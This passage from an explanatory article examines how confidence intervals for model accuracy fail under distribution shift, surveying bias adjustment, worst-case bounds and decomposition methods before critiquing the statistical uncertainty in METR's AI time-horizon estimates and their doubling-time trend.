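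The adjusted intervals also stopped shrinking as n grew, except where weighting removed the bias. There, their width fell in proportion to 1/√n, as usual. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed strongly, the width levelled off for every method.

Simple arithmetic reproduces both findings. Take a true accuracy of about 85% and a bias that averages zero but varies between domains with a standard deviation of 2 points:

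| Items per domain | Ordinary interval | Its coverage | Interval that includes the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points | 91% | ±8.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | 67% | ±4.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.7 points | 27% | ±4.0 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.2 points | 9% | ±3.9 points |

Going from 1,000 labeled items to 100,000 in the same domains makes the ordinary bootstrap interval much worse at predicting accuracy in a new domain, because the interval narrows while the differences between domains remain. The interval that accounts for those differences barely improves. The extra labels would be more useful in new domains.

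The researchers also tested the adjustment on real data from Civil Comments, a set of reader comments on online news articles labelled for toxicity. The primary metric was the share of toxic comments at each of 25 publications, and the proxy was a language model's average score. For each publication, they built an interval without using its labels and checked whether it overlapped the interval computed from those labels. The adjustment raised the overlap rate from 64% to 96%. It also widened the average interval from 0.5 to 1.3 times the width of the label-based interval, so at many publications the labels would have given a more precise estimate.

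In a collection of controlled experiments, with a predicted long-term effect as the proxy, overlap rose from 68% to 100% and relative width from 1.2 to 2.9. Overlap is an easier test to pass than coverage. Two correct, independent 95% intervals of equal width overlap more than 99% of the time, so an overlap rate of 64% is a serious failure. A rate of 96% is not enough to conclude that the adjusted intervals contain the truth 95% of the time.

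### Is the next hospital like the last eight?

Both the ±10 interval and the bias adjustment assume that the next domain is a random draw from the same population as the past ones. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, state a slightly weaker condition, that the past and future domains are exchangeable. Their order then carries no information, so the new domain is as likely as any other to be the best or the worst.

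An interval can be based on exchangeability alone, without assuming a normal distribution, but it then needs many domains. The chance that the next hospital scores below all eight previous ones is 1/9, or 11%, so the lowest score so far is only an 89% lower limit. A 95% limit needs at least 19 past hospitals, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. Duchi and colleagues' methods, which produce a range of likely answers for each item in a new domain, need the same minimum number of domains. The ±10 interval avoids this minimum by assuming a normal distribution, which eight scores can hardly test. Even with that assumption, the interval would be ±20 points with three hospitals and ±62 with two.

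A different assumption makes it possible to work with only two populations. *Calibrated inference* (2022) and *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) treat the change between populations as random, so that it adds to sampling error. In the version used by Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, the shift randomly raises or lowers the frequency of many small regions of the data. An average over n items then has a variance of about

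(1/n + δ²) × variance of one item

More data shrinks the sampling part, 1/n, but not δ². Since δ is the same for every average, the analyst can estimate it from many measured features instead of many domains. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and the differences in their patients' average characteristics have five times the variance that sampling alone would produce. Then δ² is 4 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.008. For a model with 85% accuracy, this adds variation with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points.

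Zhang and Rothenhäusler compared sales records from ten stores and found that the differences were roughly normal with inflated variance, as the shift model predicts. But a predictive model's errors may shift by a different amount than the measured features do. For example, a new scanner could greatly reduce accuracy without changing the patients' average age.

Hand-picked domains are a more common problem. If all eight hospitals are large teaching hospitals that volunteered, the spread in their accuracies doesn't measure how the model will do at small rural hospitals. If the model averaged 75% at rural hospitals, about half of them would score below the interval from 75% to 95%. Predicting each teaching hospital's accuracy from the other seven would not reveal the problem, because none of the eight is a small rural hospital.

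A trend also breaks the assumption. Suppose the eight scores come from the same hospital in eight successive years and fall steadily from 90.7% to 79.3%. They average 85% with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the interval is still 75% to 95%. If the trend continues, the next score will be 77.7%, close to the lower end of the interval, and the score two years after that will be 74.4%, below it.

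The Meta researchers suggest giving recent domains more weight when the bias drifts smoothly. Halving the weight with each year back would move the estimate for these scores to about 81%, which is better but still more than 3 points too high. The estimate would also rest on the equivalent of about three equally weighted domains. Fitting a line through the scores would predict 77.7%, assuming the decline stays linear.

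### Bounds for the worst case

Another approach is to ask how low accuracy could fall under any shift up to a certain size, instead of predicting accuracy in the next domain. Cauchois and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 for prediction sets, which should contain the right answer with a stated probability. They measure the size of a shift by a divergence between the old and new distributions, and enlarge the sets until they contain the right answer with at least the stated probability under every distribution within a divergence ρ of the old one.

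The same mathematics gives a bound on accuracy. For one common measure, half the average squared deviation of p_T(x, y)/p_S(x, y) from 1, the lowest possible accuracy is

A − √(2ρA(1 − A))

or zero if this is negative. The bound allows both the inputs and their relation to the answers to change. If A is 85%, it is about 80% for ρ = 0.01, 74% for ρ = 0.05 and 49% for ρ = 0.5. Resampling the validation items can put an interval around A, and so around each bound, but it cannot indicate which ρ to use.

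Realistic values of ρ vary widely. In one set of experiments, Cauchois and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.01, roughly the median size of the artificial shifts they had applied to nine datasets. On five of those datasets, the sizes ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, and at 3.65 the bound on accuracy is zero.

To choose ρ from data, Cauchois and colleagues look for large parts of the validation set where the prediction sets do worst, reasoning that future data could shift at least that far. This worked fairly well on rebuilt test sets. On new CIFAR-10 images, standard prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the right answer 88% of the time. On the ImageNetV2 version whose images at least 70% of workers had picked, standard sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contained it 80% of the time. The robust sets had higher coverage on both and were not much larger. Cauchois and colleagues still considered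 the right level of robustness the most glaring open question.

How large an allowance to make for shift remains an open question. In tests on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that any fixed allowance eventually fails as the corruption gets worse, while a larger allowance makes the prediction sets larger.

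*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) replaces the abstract radius with a choice of attributes, such as age and region, and a minimum size α, which are easier to discuss. The method estimates the model's average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data.

The result depends heavily on both the attributes and the size of the subset chosen. The model in the earlier example answers 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones correctly, on a validation set that is 80% easy. If difficulty is the only attribute, accuracy is 70% on the worst fifth of the data and 82.5% on the worst two-fifths. If the attributes also reveal which answers are wrong, accuracy is 50% on the worst fifth and 0% on the worst tenth. The bound also does not cover changes in how hard items with the same attributes are.

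Such a bound can still help in choosing a model. Li and colleagues compared four classifiers of satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from before 2013. DenseNet IRM looked best on average loss, but a model based on CLIP looked best on worst-case loss over location, year and other attributes. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate, and the others were 51% to 53% accurate. In Africa, the four models' accuracies fell to between 31% and 38%.

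### Splitting a drop in accuracy into parts

Once a new domain has some labels, the developer can measure the drop and look for its causes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split it into three parts. Write a(M, R) for the model's accuracy when the inputs have mix M and the relation between inputs and answers is the one in population R. For an old population P and a new one Q, the drop is

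a(P, P) − a(Q, Q) = [a(P, P) − a(S, P)] + [a(S, P) − a(S, Q)] + [a(S, Q) − a(Q, Q)]

S is a constructed distribution of inputs that are common in both populations, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The first bracket is large if the new population has more of the familiar inputs on which the model tends to make errors. The second measures the change in the relation between inputs and answers, and the third measures poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent before. To estimate the three parts, the analyst trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart and gives more weight to the items that it cannot clearly assign to either one.

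In their example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether people have a job. Its accuracy is 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The standard errors come from 500 bootstrap resamples:

| Part of the drop | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the hard, familiar inputs | 0.8 points | 0.7 | −0.5 to 2.1 |
| Changed relation between inputs and answers | 6.3 points | 1.0 | 4.4 to 8.2 |
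| Inputs rare in West Virginia | 1.4 points | 0.7 | 0.0 to 2.7 |

Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be better educated than people in West Virginia, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. Retraining on West Virginia data with education included raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

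The bootstrap intervals describe how much the three parts would vary if surveyors drew new people from the same two states. They don't apply to a third state, and they take the list of inputs as given. If the list omits education, a difference in the education of Maryland's residents counts as a change in the relation between inputs and answers. A larger survey would narrow the intervals without correcting this.

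In another example, two neural networks each lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer satellite images. Cai and colleagues estimated how much of each loss came from a changed relation between inputs and labels. The estimate was 0.0 points for the network with ordinary training and 5.3 points for the one trained to represent old and new images similarly, each with a standard error of 0.4. The estimates differ because the inputs were each network's own internal features.

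Cai and colleagues proved that a version of the bootstrap that repeatedly draws half the data without replacement is valid in large samples. They only conjecture that the ordinary bootstrap is also valid, but they recommend it because both methods gave similar standard errors. The split also requires some overlap between the populations, because S does not exist without it.

Later methods look for more specific causes. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides the parts further among individual variables and gives a confidence interval for each. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than a chosen tolerance, and then which variables could explain the loss. It keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so small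 samples tend to leave more candidates.

They applied this to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When it moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the second hospital's patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. Fixing such a fault at every site would also narrow the interval for the next hospital, whereas testing more patients at the old hospitals could not.

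## METR's time horizons: an interval with known omissions

Accuracy is sometimes an input to a further calculation. The evaluation organisation METR uses success rates on short and long tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours.

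METR reports a bootstrap interval for each time horizon. In March 2026, it also published an analysis of the errors that this interval leaves out, with a rough estimate of each one's size.

### From success rates to a horizon

The suite behind the early-2026 estimates has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks and range in length from one second to 30 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

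A model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The fit weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

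For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. This shallow curve predicts a success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and still 37% on 30-hour tasks.

### The bootstrap and its widest interval

METR runs a hierarchical bootstrap separately for each model:

1. Draw as many task families as the suite has, with replacement.
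2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw the model's attempts with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, fit a new curve and note its h.
5. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of h.

As with DigiWorld, resampling only the attempts would miss most of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent given the task's length, the figure would be about 60%.

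Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Earlier intervals had typically extended by a factor of about two on each side of the point estimate. This interval's upper bound is 5.5 times the point estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task.

The interval widened because the model was near the limit of what the suite could measure. Only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Near its midpoint, the fitted curve falls by only about 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. If a resample contains easier long tasks, and success on them is 10 points higher, the horizon roughly doubles. Differences of that size are common with 19 tasks. The suite lacked longer tasks that the model mostly failed, which would have constrained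 the curve.

A test on a different suite shows how much such tasks can change an estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's model does when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the suite's benchmarks, and its estimated horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail them all, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. The new interval, from 8 minutes to an hour, excluded the old estimate.

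METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The lower figure is well inside the interval, as expected if the difference comes from the chance inclusion of a few tasks that the model does well on.

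### Errors that every resample repeats

The bootstrap varies the tasks and attempts, but each resample uses the same recorded human times and the same fitting method. If either is wrong, all the resampled horizons share the error.

One such error came from a mistake in METR's code. Until 3 March 2026, the code included a regularisation term that penalised steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The old intervals did not reveal this error, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

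The shape of the logistic curve is a harder problem, because the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and language models occasionally fail even these. A failure where the predicted success rate is 99.9% worsens the fit greatly, so fitting produces a shallower curve that predicts more failures on short tasks. This curve crosses 50% at a longer task length than a steeper curve would, and 80% at a shorter one.

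METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The cause is model misspecification. The true success rates do not follow the assumed curve, so the fit is wrong in every resample, as it is when Hesterberg fits a straight line to curved data.

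METR also tried about a dozen other ways to fit the success rates, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow for some failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for all models and put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

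The third problem is noise in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably rank that high partly because errors made their times too long, just as the best of many models scores highest partly by luck. Noise also weakens the measured relation between task length and success, which makes the fitted curve shallower.

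METR tried two corrections. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to a dataset with no noise. It lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But the extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

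| Error | Effect of correcting it on recent 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation mistake (since corrected) | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Noise in human times | About 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0 to 50% |

METR responds that reasonable alternatives mostly give horizons inside the published intervals. This is true, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that falling inside it is a weak test. Most of the alternatives also lower the 50% horizon, which suggests that the interval is centred too high. When METR corrected for noise and used only private tasks, four curves gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, on both sides of the interval's lower end.

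To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the true horizon is typically 30% below the estimate and sampling errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. An interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would still contain the true horizon about 91% of the time. Coverage would fall to 83% for an interval that extends by a factor of two each way, and to 12% if METR added so many similar tasks that the interval extended by a factor of only 1.25.

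### Two reanalyses from late 2026

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) added the uncertainty in times based on few human attempts, failed attempts or only an expert's guess, which widened the horizons' intervals by just 14%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

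These results differ so much because independent errors average out. If the times for 50 tasks had independent errors, typically by a factor of 2.3, their geometric mean would be off by only about 12%. If METR had hired people who were all slower than the intended experts by that factor, the mean would be off by a factor of 2.3, however many tasks it included.

Whose completion times should set the standard is unclear. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR also ignores failed attempts, since people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, whereas METR's corrections for noise lowered them.

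Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the link between human time and difficulty. METR's curve assumes that the log odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Their models replace the straight line with a flexible curve f, shared by all the AI models:

log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the ability of the AI model. They fitted two versions of this approach to 26 AI models. In the fuller version, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty. Both versions predicted success on task families left out of the fit better than the straight line did, by all 12 measures.

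The estimated curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's reassurance about alternative methods was based mainly on Opus 4.6, whose interval is unusually wide, and doesn't hold for all of these older models.

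There is less agreement about the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are about ten times too high because they ignore how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR's own alternative methods mostly give higher 80% horizons. For Opus 4.6, these methods include rolling averages of the observed success rates, which assume no particular curve, and none of them reduces the horizon by anything close to a factor of ten.

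### New tasks and real work

METR's intervals account for the chance that another sample of similar tasks would have been easier or harder, but not for distribution shift between METR's tasks and the work people want done.

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and allow automatic scoring. Much real work involves other people, knowledge of an existing project and results that are hard to judge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when automatic tests score it. One of the original study's authors also wrote for METR that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

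*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The comparison is indirect, because Naam converted scores on another capability index into METR-style horizons, and the companies' methods may differ from METR's. Even so, a factor of 33 is far larger than anything in METR's list of omissions.

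When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the new estimates for 14 models generally fell inside the old intervals. This is some evidence that the intervals allow for the choice of tasks, but little evidence about real work, because the new suite contained the same general kinds of tasks.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. It changed the tasks more thoroughly for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new estimates come from a different population of tasks, so they can differ from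 older estimates because the tasks changed as well as because AI improved.

The models were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. In one such task, they designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why the doubling time barely moves

METR's best-known result is the trend in its time horizons. The original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart as it stood before the November update. Many errors in the horizons have little effect on the doubling time.

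Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months. That is four doublings, or one every four months. If all the human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, the true horizons are about 26 minutes and 7 hours, which is still four doublings. On a logarithmic scale, the error adds the same constant to every model's horizon:

log(measured horizon) = log(true horizon) + log(2.3)

The constant raises or lowers the whole trend line but does not change its slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons changed much more.

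Errors that increase with task length affect the slope, but not by much over a long period. The original tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of 2.3 and the shortest not at all, with a steady increase in between, the true range would be 12.1 doublings, so the correct doubling time would be about 10% longer.

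Over a shorter period, the same kind of error can matter more. If METR overstates the lengths of all tasks longer than two hours by a factor of two, the rise from 1 to 16 hours is actually a rise from 1 to 8, and the doubling time is 5.3 months instead of 4. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so an error in their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which the available data could not test, that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

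The distortion from the flat part of Nguyen and Fithian's curve doesn't cancel out of the trend either. The flat part applies to every AI model but distorts only the horizons within a certain range, so part of the trend looks steeper than the underlying improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

A constant gap between METR's tasks and real work would also leave the doubling time unchanged. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each, the horizon on real work would be about 20 months behind the horizon on the benchmark. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If the gap is widening, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's figure, and finding out how much longer requires repeated measurements of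 real work.
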